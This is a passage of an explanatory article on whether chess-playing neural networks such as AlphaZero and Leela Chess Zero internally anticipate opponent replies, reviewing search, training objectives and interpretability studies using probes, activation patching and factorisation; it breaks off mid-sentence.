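# Learned look-ahead and predicted opponent replies in chess-playing neural networks

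## How a chess network chooses a move in one pass

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero are chess programs built around a neural network. DeepMind published AlphaZero in 2017, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project with the same design. Normally, a search program runs the network hundreds or thousands of times per move to explore possible continuations. The network can also play alone, running once on a position and giving each legal move a probability. Below, "Leela" means this network alone, and "the full engine" means the network together with its search program.

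*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses the following puzzle as its running example. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only response is to take it with a pawn, so White loses the knight without capturing anything in return. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. No other first move wins, so the rook move would not be checkmate if White played it first.

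Leela chooses the knight move without ever receiving the position after the capture as an input. It may have learned that a knight on that square tends to win when the pieces are arranged in a certain way. Or it may represent the rook's later move to h4 somewhere between input and output, and use that to choose the knight move. Look-ahead means using a representation of a future move to choose the present one.

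Black makes a capture between White's two moves. Does Leela represent that capture too, and if so, is it modeling the opponent or only representing a fact about the position?

A "move" here is one action by one player, which chess players call a ply or half-move, so the line above has three moves. The player makes the first and third, and the opponent makes the second.

### Policy, value and the best reply

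Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write AlphaZero's network as a function with two outputs:

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ is the network's weights, which training adjusts. The policy **p** contains a probability for each move. The value v estimates how the game will end for the side to move, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. Leela's value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

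A program can choose moves using either output alone, but only policy play does so in one pass. In policy play, the program runs the network once and takes the move with the highest probability. In value play, it makes each legal move in turn, runs the network on each resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the worst value. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) counts this as 20 runs per move, a deliberately low estimate of the number of legal moves. Value play also involves a little look-ahead outside the network, since the program makes the player's move before running the network.

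The opponent's best reply has an exact definition. Write T(s, a) for the position that follows when a player makes move a in position s, and V(s) for the true worth of a position to the side to move, given correct play by both sides afterwards. Unless move a ends the game, the best reply to it is

b* = argmin_b V(T(T(s, a), b)),

that is, the move b that leaves the first player worst off. The first player's best move is the one that makes this minimum as high as possible:

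a* = argmax_a min_b V(T(T(s, a), b)).

The principal variation is the sequence of moves from a given position when both sides play their best move each turn. In the running puzzle, it is knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4.

The formula does not depend on who the opponent is, so a beginner and a world champion have the same best reply in the same position, whatever they would actually play. The best move is defined in terms of the opponent's best reply, but a network can output the right move without computing that reply if the position resembles enough others in which a similar move was right.

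### How the search program gets a reply

In the full engine there is no mystery about where the opponent's move comes from. The search program is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out Leela's version. For each move a in each position s of the tree, the program stores the policy probability P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it has evaluated below that move. Each iteration starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest

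Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits. The factor c sets the balance between the two terms and grows slowly with the number of visits. When an iteration reaches a new position, the program runs the network once to get a value for the position and a probability for each available move. It then passes the value back along the path, flipping the sign at every move because what is good for one side is bad for the other. The program scores checkmates and drawn positions exactly, without the network. When the search reaches its limit, the program plays the move with the most visits.

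In the knight puzzle, an iteration that follows the knight to g6 reaches a position with Black to move. The program turns the board around, enters Black's pieces as the mover's own, and runs the same network. The policy output then gives probabilities for Black's moves, and since Black has only one legal reply, the pawn capture gets all of the probability. When a later iteration follows the capture, the program turns the board back and gets probabilities for White's moves. Once an iteration tries moving the rook to h4, the program finds checkmate, scores it as a win, and passes the result back up to the knight move.

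The opponent in the tree is the same network playing the other side. Silver and colleagues describe the iterations as simulated games of self-play. They ran 800 for each move in AlphaZero's training games, then trained the policy output to match the search results. They also point out that MCTS averages the values below a move instead of taking the minimum over replies used in the formula above. In practice, the search increasingly visits the strongest replies, so the average moves towards that minimum.

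In a single pass, the network processes only one position, with the board in one orientation. Any effect the pawn capture has on the choice of the knight move must therefore arise within that computation.

### How well a single pass plays

Chess networks play very well without search, though search still makes them much stronger. The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%.

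In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 270 million parameters to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, then the strongest conventional engine. At each turn, their program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the best predicted result. On the chess site Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. First, humans resign lost games, while programs play on, and the network is sometimes poor at finishing off a won position. Second, humans and programs seldom play each other, so ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. Third, programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

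The stronger results now come from the Leela project's transformers, a type of network that the next part describes. The best network in *Chessformer*, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters. With policy play, its rating is 2374, higher than that of the 270-million-parameter network, and it uses less than 2% as much computation per move.

| Network | How it chooses | Elo | Puzzles solved | Source |
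|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | policy, one pass | 1777 | 56.1% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| AlphaZero | 400 search iterations | 2470 | 95.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, T82 network | policy, one pass | 2292 | 88.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, T82 network | 400 search iterations | 2858 | 99.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | one run per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% | Ruoss and colleagues |
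| Leela-CF | policy, one pass | 2374 | 93.5% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela-CF | value, one run per legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | Monroe and colleagues |

The ratings come from two tournaments, but they are roughly comparable because Monroe and colleagues fixed the 270-million-parameter network at its rating from the earlier one. Search added 566 points to the T82 network's rating and 693 to AlphaZero's. Leela-CF, using value play and no search tree, is level with AlphaZero at 400 iterations. In this table, a puzzle counts as solved if the program found all of the player's moves in the line. However, the program chose those moves one at a time, with the opponent's replies already on the board, so a high score does not by itself show that the network had worked out the whole line at the start.

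Most research on look-ahead concerns an older and somewhat weaker Leela network. Sandmann and colleagues measured its rating at 2268 in their own tournament. It also played on Lichess as a bot, only against other bots, and on 28 October 2026 its ratings there were 2306 in bullet, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid, listed from least to most thinking time. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot with a slightly smaller Leela network that passed 2600 in blitz and rapid, and they place it clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer network, BT4, won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100, also with one pass per move.

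### Two networks and what goes into them

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaZero's convolutional network as a stack of 20 blocks. Each block produces 256 numbers, called activations, for every square of the board, or 16,384 in total. A block applies two convolutions, each of which computes a square's new numbers from the old ones on that square and its immediate neighbours. The block then adds the result to its input. Information can therefore travel at most two squares per block and needs about four blocks to cross the board. The policy output covers 73 possible moves, defined by direction and distance, for a piece on each square, or 4,672 in all. The program discards the illegal ones.

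The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its sequence has one position for each of the 64 squares, whereas a language model's has one for each token (a word or piece of a word). It has 15 layers and holds 768 numbers per square. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters, as does *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), but Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for the network of the same name.

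Each layer has 24 attention heads, for a total of 360. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, and each weight sets how much information one square receives from another. A single head can therefore move information from h4 to g6 in one step, without passing through the squares between. Leela also does not have to learn all of the board's geometry, because the input for each square marks every other square that some piece could reach from it in one move on an empty board.

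The policy output matters for everything that follows. From the final numbers on each square i, Leela computes a "source" vector x_i and a "target" vector y_i. The score, or logit, of a move from square i to square j is the product of the two,

ℓ(i → j) = x_i · y_j,

and after the illegal moves are gone, each move's probability is e^ℓ divided by the sum of e^ℓ over all legal moves. The score of the knight move thus depends directly on two squares only, the one the knight leaves and g6, its target square. The numbers on h4 do not enter into it. If the coming mate on h4 is to count in the knight's favour, some earlier layer has to bring that information to the squares from which Leela reads its move scores. This gives researchers something definite to look for, and it is much of the reason why Leela has been easier to study than AlphaZero.

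Both networks receive the board as a stack of 8 × 8 grids. One grid marks the mover's pawns, another marks the opponent's pawns, and so on for all six types of piece. The grids separate pieces by mover and opponent rather than by colour, and the program always orients the board from the mover's side. Other grids record castling rights, repeated positions and the count towards the fifty-move draw. AlphaZero's stack has 119 grids and Leela's has 112. Most of them encode the current board and the seven before it.

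To find Black's move, the search program enters Black's pieces as "own" and reads the policy. During White's single pass, however, Black's pieces stay in the "opposing" grids, so the network cannot simply reuse its normal way of choosing a move to predict Black's reply. If it works out the pawn capture at all, it has to use whatever mechanism it learned in training for predicting the moves of "opposing" pieces.

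Neither network receives any information about who the opponent is, such as a name, rating, clock time or earlier games. The closest input is the seven past boards, which show the opponent's last four moves, and the copy of Leela used in most of these experiments was trained further to work without them. A chess network can be designed to take in information about the opponent. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues also built, predicts the moves of human players and receives both sides' ratings as input.

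### Patching, ablation and probes

Activation patching is one of three basic tools researchers use to find out what happens between input and output. It starts with two positions, the original and a copy with one small change. In the knight puzzle, Jenner and colleagues change what stands on h6. They run Leela on both boards and save all the activations. Then they run it on the original again, but overwrite the activations at one place, such as the 768 numbers for h4 after a middle layer, with those from the altered board. The rest of the computation continues as usual. If the knight move now gets a much lower probability, the overwritten numbers contained information about the original position that the output depends on.

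The result of patching also depends on how the board was altered. If the change spoils White's mate but leaves Black's capture as good as before, the activations that encode the capture will be much the same in both runs, and swapping them will do little even if Leela relies on them. A small effect is therefore much harder to interpret than a large one, which is good evidence that the information matters.

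Jenner and colleagues measure the effects in log-odds. The odds of a move with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The average reduction in one of their main experiments was 1.88. For a move that starts at 50%:

- The odds are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and the log-odds are ln 1 = 0.
- After the intervention the log-odds are 0 − 1.88 = −1.88.
- The odds are now e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153.
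- The probability is 0.153 / 1.153 ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

The intervention divides the odds by about 6.6, whatever their starting value. A move that starts at 90% falls to 58%, while one that starts at 99% falls only to about 94%. The same reduction in log-odds can therefore change the decision in one position and have little visible effect in another. Log-odds are still a suitable measure for this network because they are in the same units that Leela adds up: a move's log-odds equal its score minus a term that depends only on the other moves' scores.

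Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets an internal value to zero and observes how the output changes. Zeroing a single attention weight, such as the one through which g6 takes in information from h4, cuts one connection between two squares and leaves everything else in place. But the network may never encounter a value of zero there in normal operation, so the damage could be general rather than specific to the future move. Jenner and colleagues therefore also ablate other parts, which should have nothing to do with the future move, and compare the damage.

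A probe is a small model that takes a network's activations as input and learns to predict some fact from them, such as the square where the player's next piece will land. It does not change the network. The researcher trains the probe on positions where the answer is available and tests it on new ones. The simplest kind is linear. McGrath and colleagues fit w · z + b, where z is the list of activations in one layer, and w and b are numbers the probe learns.

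An accurate probe shows that information can be read from the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues note that their method measures correlation, not causation. Accuracy is also hard to interpret, especially for the opponent's replies. No layer can contain more information than the input did, and Black's best reply follows from the position and the rules, so a large enough probe could in principle work it out from the bare board. The probe should therefore be small, and its accuracy should be compared with a baseline. McGrath and colleagues use probes on the raw input as their baseline, and Jenner and colleagues use probes on a copy of Leela with random weights. If the probe on the trained network does much better, the layers below it have already done part of the computation needed to find the move.

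## Why training on search results rewards anticipating replies

A network will learn to compute the opponent's reply only if doing so improves its score in training. AlphaZero's training rewards this because the network has to reproduce, from the position alone, the outcome of a search that examined replies.

### The training loop

Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero from random weights, with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Training then repeats these steps:

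1. The program plays a game against itself. In each position s it runs a search guided by the current network, then converts the visit counts into probabilities: π(a) = N(s, a) / Σ_b N(s, b).
2. It draws a move at random from these probabilities, whichever side is to move, so the games vary.
3. When the game ends, it stores every position with its π and the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the side to move.
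4. It takes batches of stored positions and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss below.
5. The new weights guide the next games.

The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss pulls the value output towards the game's result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, which is lowest when the two match. The third keeps the weights small. For chess, the training loop ran for nine hours and 44 million games, and it updated the weights 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time.

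The slope of the cross-entropy term with respect to the network's score for move a is p(a) − π(a). Training therefore lowers the score of a move that the network rates more highly than the search did and raises the score of a move that it underrates, with larger corrections for larger disagreements. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2022 paper on attacking the Go program KataGo, describes each training step as a policy-improvement operator, in which the search improves on the network's policy and training moves the network towards the improved version. The network learns little from a search that is too short because, as KataGo's developer David Wu points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), such a search usually stays close to the network's own preferences.

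According to Sandmann and colleagues, Leela's training search stops once further visits barely change the distribution of visits over the available moves, so its length varies. The program also adds random noise to the policy probabilities in the current position and treats each unvisited move there as a certain win. Every legal move therefore gets at least one visit, even if the network rates it as terrible.

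According to Jenner and colleagues, the Leela network used in most look-ahead experiments learned by supervised learning from searches guided by an earlier model, not from its own games. They consider this objective similar to that of AlphaZero, whose network also learns to match the output of a whole search. The method is common in the Leela project. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) distinguishes "T" networks, which learn from their own games, from "J" networks, which learn from the T networks' records and play better. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the newer BT4 network as also having a "supervised, search-derived origin". The opponent's moves in these records come from another network paired with a search program, which bears on the later question of whether a predicted reply could be a form of self-prediction.

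### A capture that the search rejects

In an invented example, White can take a pawn with the queen or play a quiet move. The network gives the capture a probability of 80% and the quiet move 20%. Black has one strong reply to the capture, a knight move that wins the queen.

From White's side, the position after the capture looks good, with a value of +0.4. It stays at +0.4 after harmless replies but drops to −0.9 after the knight move. The quiet move is worth +0.1 whenever the search tries it. The search uses the same selection formula as before, so at each iteration it picks the move with the higher

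Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where N is the total number of visits to both moves. Let c = 1, and leave out the noise.

The first two iterations try each move once. The capture then scores 0.4 + 0.8 × √2 / 2 ≈ 0.97, against 0.1 + 0.2 × √2 / 2 ≈ 0.24 for the quiet move. The next three iterations return to the capture and find only harmless replies. The sixth tries the knight move in reply to the capture. This reply is worth +0.9 to Black, so we assume that every later iteration through the capture also follows it. After one more visit, the capture's average falls to −0.03 and its score is −0.03 + 0.8 × √7 / 7 ≈ 0.27. The quiet move now scores 0.1 + 0.2 × √7 / 2 ≈ 0.36, so the search switches to it.

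| Iterations | Visits to the capture | Visits to the quiet move | Average value of the capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | +0.40 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | −0.03 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 13 | 87 | −0.50 |
| 800 | 27 | 773 | −0.71 |

After 800 iterations, the training target is 3.4% for the capture and 96.6% for the quiet move. The network's probabilities of 80% and 20% give a cross-entropy of 1.56, while a perfect match would give 0.15. Training therefore pushes the capture's score down strongly. If training succeeds, the network will reject the capture in a single pass, without searching to find the knight move.

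The target consists of one number for each of White's moves, so it does not include the knight move. The numbers could have been exactly the same if a rook had won the queen instead. The target therefore directly rewards the network for correctly judging that the capture fails, and only indirectly for working out which reply refutes it.

The strength of the indirect reward depends on the other positions in training. If captures of this kind are nearly always bad when the queen ends up deep in enemy territory, a rule about where the queen lands would do almost as well as looking for the reply. But if many positions look alike except that in some a pawn blocks the knight's move, that rule would often be wrong. To match the targets in those positions, the network needs something that depends on whether the knight move is available.

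Training the value output also rewards anticipating replies. The program draws its moves at random from the visit counts, so White will occasionally play the capture in a training game. Most of those games will end badly for White, so the value output will learn to rate the position after the capture as worse for White. The policy and value outputs share the same layers, so the policy output can also use whatever the network computes to judge that a queen is in danger. The same games train the network to find the knight move when it is Black's turn, though the input then represents Black's pieces as the mover's own.

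### Evidence from Hex that the search comes first

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied when AlphaZero-style training transfers the search's abilities to the network. It used Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board with a chain. Pieces are never moved or captured.

The simplest pattern Hex players learn is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them and filling either cell connects them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Hex is a useful comparison for a study of anticipated replies because knowing a bridge means knowing how to answer each of the opponent's attempts to break it.

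Lovering and colleagues took an agent trained on a 9 × 9 board and examined 21 checkpoints, which are copies of it saved during training. They tested nine concepts in two ways:

- **Probes.** For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards with or without the pattern and trained a linear probe on each layer to tell the two apart. As a baseline, they trained probes on boards with the cells shuffled in a consistent way, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns.
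- **Behavioural tests.** For each concept, they built 100 boards. For the useful patterns, such as the bridge, the opponent was about to complete a winning chain, and the agent had to give the right answers or lose. They compared the moves chosen by the search with those of the policy alone.

The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training. The search's pass rate rose before the policy's, and behaviour began to improve before probe accuracy did. By the end of training, the agent could use all the useful patterns to win. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search seems to discover the concepts, and that the network learns them as it is trained to match the search.

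The agent did worse with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on such cells in about a quarter of the tests. This fits the training objective. A wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already won, so neither the result nor the search does much to train the network to avoid it.

The order of events is suggestive but not very surprising, because a search can solve a forced position by trying the moves, without any concept of a bridge. Lovering and colleagues also call the search's lead unsurprising, though they note that the network could have learned the concepts first through its value output. They acknowledge that all of their tests of useful patterns have the same basic solution, which is to interrupt a chain that is about to win. An agent that had learned only this might pass many of them. They also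 did not intervene on the network to see whether its play depends on what the probes detect.

For chess, the larger gap is that the probes test for patterns on the current board rather than for a particular future move. In the behavioural tests, the opponent has already played a move to break the connection before the agent has to respond.

### Networks trained outright to predict the reply

Developers can also train a network explicitly to predict the opponent's next move. An early forerunner in chess was NeuroChess, a 1995 program that used a small network with 175 handcrafted inputs. According to Silver and colleagues, the network learned to predict the result of the game and the features of the position two moves later. That span includes a reply by the opponent, but the network did not predict the reply itself. NeuroChess won 13% of its games against the conventional program GnuChess.

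The clearest results come from Go. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained DarkForest on records of human games. From each position, the network predicted the next few moves of both sides, with a separate output for each move. Tian and Zhu hoped this would direct training toward longer plans and give the network more to learn from in each position.

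Against the Go program Pachi, networks trained to predict two or three moves had a win rate 10 to 15 percentage points higher than a network trained to predict only the next move. The two-move network's only additional prediction was the opponent's reply, so predicting the reply was enough to produce a gain. Their accuracy at predicting the next human move improved much less. DarkForest also received the opponent's rank as an input, which AlphaZero and Leela do not, so its predicted reply could in principle differ between weak and strong opponents.

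KataGo brought the idea into AlphaZero-style training. Wu gave the policy part of the network a second output, which predicts the opponent's move on the next turn. Its target is the set of visit probabilities that the search produces on that turn, and it adds this term to the loss:

−0.15 · Σ_m π_opp(m) log p_opp(m).

The factor 0.15 gives the reply much less weight than the player's own move. The program never uses the prediction to choose a move or to guide its search.

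Wu measured the effect by training for about two days without the extra target. That run ended with a rating of 1255, compared with 1329 for the main run after the same amount of self-play computation. It took about 1.3 times as much training as the main run to reach 1255. The gap was small early in training and grew later.

The network has to predict the reply before the player has moved, so a good prediction takes account of the player's own likely moves. In the knight puzzle, a chess network that predicts replies should give the pawn capture on g6 no more probability than it gives the knight moving there.

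KataGo predicts its own move and the opponent's reply from the same final numbers at each point of the board, through a single linear step, so its network encodes a prediction of the reply by design. Wu explains the rating gain as regularisation, meaning that the extra target helps keep the network from fitting chance patterns in the training data. This could improve the shared layers even if the choice of move never depended on the predicted reply, so the gain does not show that KataGo uses the prediction to choose its own move.

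Both of these results are for Go, and it is less clear how much Leela uses the method. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that Leela's transformers have several auxiliary policy and value targets, which were inspired by research in Go and added to speed up training. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the network that Jenner and colleagues studied has three outputs: the policy, the value and the number of moves left in the game. None of them predicts the opponent's reply. That does not completely rule out a reply target during training, since developers can remove an output before they release a network. The chess models that Monroe and colleagues trained have only policy and value outputs.

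Networks like these would learn to represent the reply only if doing so helped them predict the ordinary targets. The worked example shows why it could help, but the loss depends only on the outputs and the size of the weights, so a network that relies on familiar patterns can score just as well. A network can also fail to match a good target. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's training search nearly always favours the solution, even on puzzles where Leela's final output does not. Determining whether a chess network has learned to represent the opponent's reply therefore requires examining its activations.

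## Opponent move maps in AlphaZero's activations

AlphaZero's network has no output for the opponent's reply, but some of its activations track where the opponent's pieces can go. McGrath and colleagues found these activations in 2021 with a method that needs no labels, and they also trained probes to detect threats. Their evidence doesn't show whether the network also picks out the best of these moves.

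### Splitting activations into factors

Non-negative matrix factorisation extracts patterns that recur in the activations, whatever they represent, whereas a probe can detect only what a researcher has thought to test for. The method requires non-negative values, and AlphaZero's activations satisfy this because each block replaces negative values with zero.

McGrath and colleagues arranged each block's activations in a table Z, with 64 rows for the squares and 256 columns, and approximated it as the product of two smaller tables:

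Z ≈ ΩF

F has 36 rows, called factors, and each is a fixed pattern of 256 numbers. Ω has one row per square, with 36 weights that say how much of each factor to add up to reproduce that square's activations. To find the factors for a block, McGrath and colleagues stacked its activations from 10,000 randomly chosen positions, which makes 640,000 rows, and solved

min ‖Z_all − Ω_all F‖², with every entry of Ω_all and F at least zero.

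The factors are the same for all positions, and only the weights differ. Because no entry is negative, factors can't cancel each other out, so they tend to represent separate components of the activations.

A factor is a list of 256 numbers. To interpret it, McGrath and colleagues shaded each of the 64 squares in a position by the factor's weight on that square. If the shading covers the squares a bishop could reach, the factor looks like a map of the bishop's moves. This interpretation assumes that the numbers stored for a square are about that square, which the architecture encourages but does not guarantee.

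### Four of the 720 factors

With 36 factors in each of 20 blocks, there were 720 to interpret. McGrath and colleagues present four as examples:

- **The player's diagonal moves.** The shading marks squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally.
- **The opponent's diagonal moves.** This is the same kind of map for the other side.
- **A count of opposing pieces.** In the third block, the shading on a square gets darker the more of the opponent's pieces can move there.
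- **Good moves for the player.** Darker squares seem to mark better moves. In one position, the opponent has left a queen undefended on d2, and the map marks that square.

The diagonal maps take several blocks to form. In the first block they show only short moves, and only towards the upper right of the board. Information crosses the board only a few squares per block, so a bishop on a1 cannot affect the activations for h8 until several blocks later. A bishop's range also depends on whether the squares along its path are empty, and that information spreads just as gradually.

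Some individual activations also respond to how a piece moves. McGrath and colleagues used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to measure how each activation varies with the pieces on the board. In the first block, two of the activations for e4 respond to an opposing rook or queen on e5. Both pieces move along ranks and files, so the activations seem to detect that type of move rather than a particular piece.

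McGrath and colleagues think the count of opposing pieces probably helps the network work out exchanges, and they take it as a sign that the network considers the opponent's possible moves early on. However, they interpreted the factors by eye, using 50 randomly chosen positions, and they say an interpretation isn't definitive until it has been tested quantitatively, ideally by changing the input. They also could not explain most of the factors in later blocks. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the activations at a square may no longer describe that square, or that the factors may represent something too complex to understand on its own.

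This gap matters because a network would need to identify the opponent's possible moves before choosing between them, so any such choice would probably happen in the later blocks. When McGrath and colleagues published their work in *PNAS* in 2022, they moved the details of the factorisation to the supplement, and most of the later factors were still unexplained.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* provides some of the missing validation, though for Leela's BT4 network rather than AlphaZero. It breaks each layer's computation into many features, only a few of which are active on any square, and checks some of them against explicit chess rules. One feature marks squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one. It has 67% precision (the rule holds in 67% of the cases where the feature is active) and 10% recall (the feature is active in 10% of the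 cases where the rule holds). Another marks squares where an opposing rook or queen could give check within two moves, with 98% precision and 40% recall. Recall may be low because several narrower features each cover some of the cases.

The same work also tested whether such features affect the choice of move. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers removed features one at a time and found that those for the squares an opposing rook defends influence the probability of the mating move. This is causal evidence that information about the opponent's possible moves can affect the network's choice, although it comes from only one position.

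### Probes for threats

McGrath and colleagues also trained sparse linear probes on each block of AlphaZero, using positions from human games. One probe predicts whether the opponent could checkmate the player in one move if it were the opponent's turn. The training and test sets had equal numbers of positions with and without such a threat, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The probe becomes more accurate all the way through the network. Probes for check and for the chance to capture the opponent's queen also improve over the first few blocks, partly because the move maps form gradually. A probe can detect a threat to the queen in an early block if the capturing piece is close, but only in later blocks if the piece is across the board.

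The probe for Stockfish's combined score of all the threats in a position, however, does best in an early block and then gets much worse. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses the information and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Probing only the last block would therefore miss some of what the network computes about threats.

In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself performs "at least a single-move lookahead" without relying on the search program. In the journal version, they say only that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded". This weaker claim is closer to what the probes can support, since they do not test whether the threat affects the choice of move.

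A second argument for look-ahead comes from the errors of a probe that McGrath and colleagues trained to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. In 12 of its largest errors, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so the network's value output has to allow for the coming recapture. Stockfish's formula does not need to, because its search continues until the exchange is over. This explanation is plausible, but the capture is the player's own move, so these errors provide no evidence about the opponent's reply.

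In a network other than AlphaZero, probes stayed accurate even when the network played badly. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Probes for 172 concepts, including threats to individual pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Yet Maia-2 chose the best move in 14% of positions at ratings below 1200 and in 89% at ratings of 1800 to 1999.

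Selecting positions this way guarantees a large gap in behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the probes would stay accurate. Retraining only the output layer, separately for each concept, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%. The earlier layers therefore contained enough information to find most of the best moves, but the original output layer did not fully use it. AlphaZero's network could likewise encode a mate threat without fully using it.

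### Possible replies and the best reply

The maps and probes show that AlphaZero's network computes which moves the opponent could make and some of their immediate consequences, but not that it identifies the best reply.

The opponent move maps differ from a prediction of the opponent's best reply in two ways. First, they describe the current board, before the player has moved, but the best reply b* depends on the player's move a, which can block a line, capture a piece or give check. Second, finding the best reply requires comparing the outcomes of the available replies, and the maps show only which squares the opponent's pieces can reach.

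In the knight puzzle, a black pawn guards g6, so a map of the squares that Black's pieces guard would include g6 along with many others. The map would not show that Black has to capture the knight once it lands on g6. For that, the network would have to connect the capture to the knight's move and identify it as Black's only legal reply.

A network could use the maps to rule out many bad moves without predicting any particular reply. It could estimate whether a piece would be safe on a square by comparing the number of opposing pieces that can capture there with the number of its own pieces that can recapture.

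The mate-threat probe comes closest to predicting the opponent's best reply, because if the opponent threatens mate in one and the player does not stop it, the mating move is the best reply. But the probe only indicates whether such a threat exists on the current board, which may change once the player has moved. It does not identify the mating move.

### Concept vectors from good and bad lines

Later work on AlphaZero considers whole lines of play. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in the network that could explain why its search prefers one line to another. They ran the search from a position, took the line it preferred, and paired it with a worse line from the same search tree. They then ran the network on every position in both lines and looked for a vector v that separates them:

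min ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every depth t up to T.

Here z_t⁺ is the list of activations for the position t moves into the good line, and z_t⁻ is the same for the bad line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. The resulting v represents something more present throughout the good line than in the bad one. For things that the good line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The lines were 5 or 10 moves deep, and the bad ones had to have a clearly lower value or fewer visits.

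Schut and colleagues next tested whether the concept behind each vector could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that fit the vector, then checked whether it chose the same moves as the full network in new positions of the same kind. They discarded 97.6% of the vectors because the weaker version already knew the concept. A further test removed 27.1% of the rest because they did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

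They then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The raw scores are in the final version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The four matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the lines and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, with the largest gain from 0 to 5 out of 12. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

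Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample was small. They acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that studying AlphaZero's lines may just have prompted the grandmasters to look for less natural moves. All four studied lines for the concepts they were tested on, so the experiment cannot distinguish this effect from learning a specific concept.

The method does not isolate the opponent's moves. One of its settings uses only every second position in a line, which gives a concept for one side rather than both. This is useful because the activations along a line alternate between the two players' points of view. But the setting selects positions by whose turn it is, and after the first two moves of a line, every position reflects moves by both sides.

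A more basic limitation is that the search program supplies the opponent's replies and plays them on the board before the network processes the later positions. A concept vector can therefore help explain why one line is better than another, but it does not show that the network represented any of the moves in those lines when it processed the starting position.

### Contrastive sparse autoencoders on Leela

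*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) adapted this approach to a convolutional version of Leela. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Poupart's version receives the activations for the starting position together with those for a later position from either a good line or a bad one.

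It divides the features into two groups, c for what the two lines have in common and d for what differs between them. Training adds this term to the usual loss:

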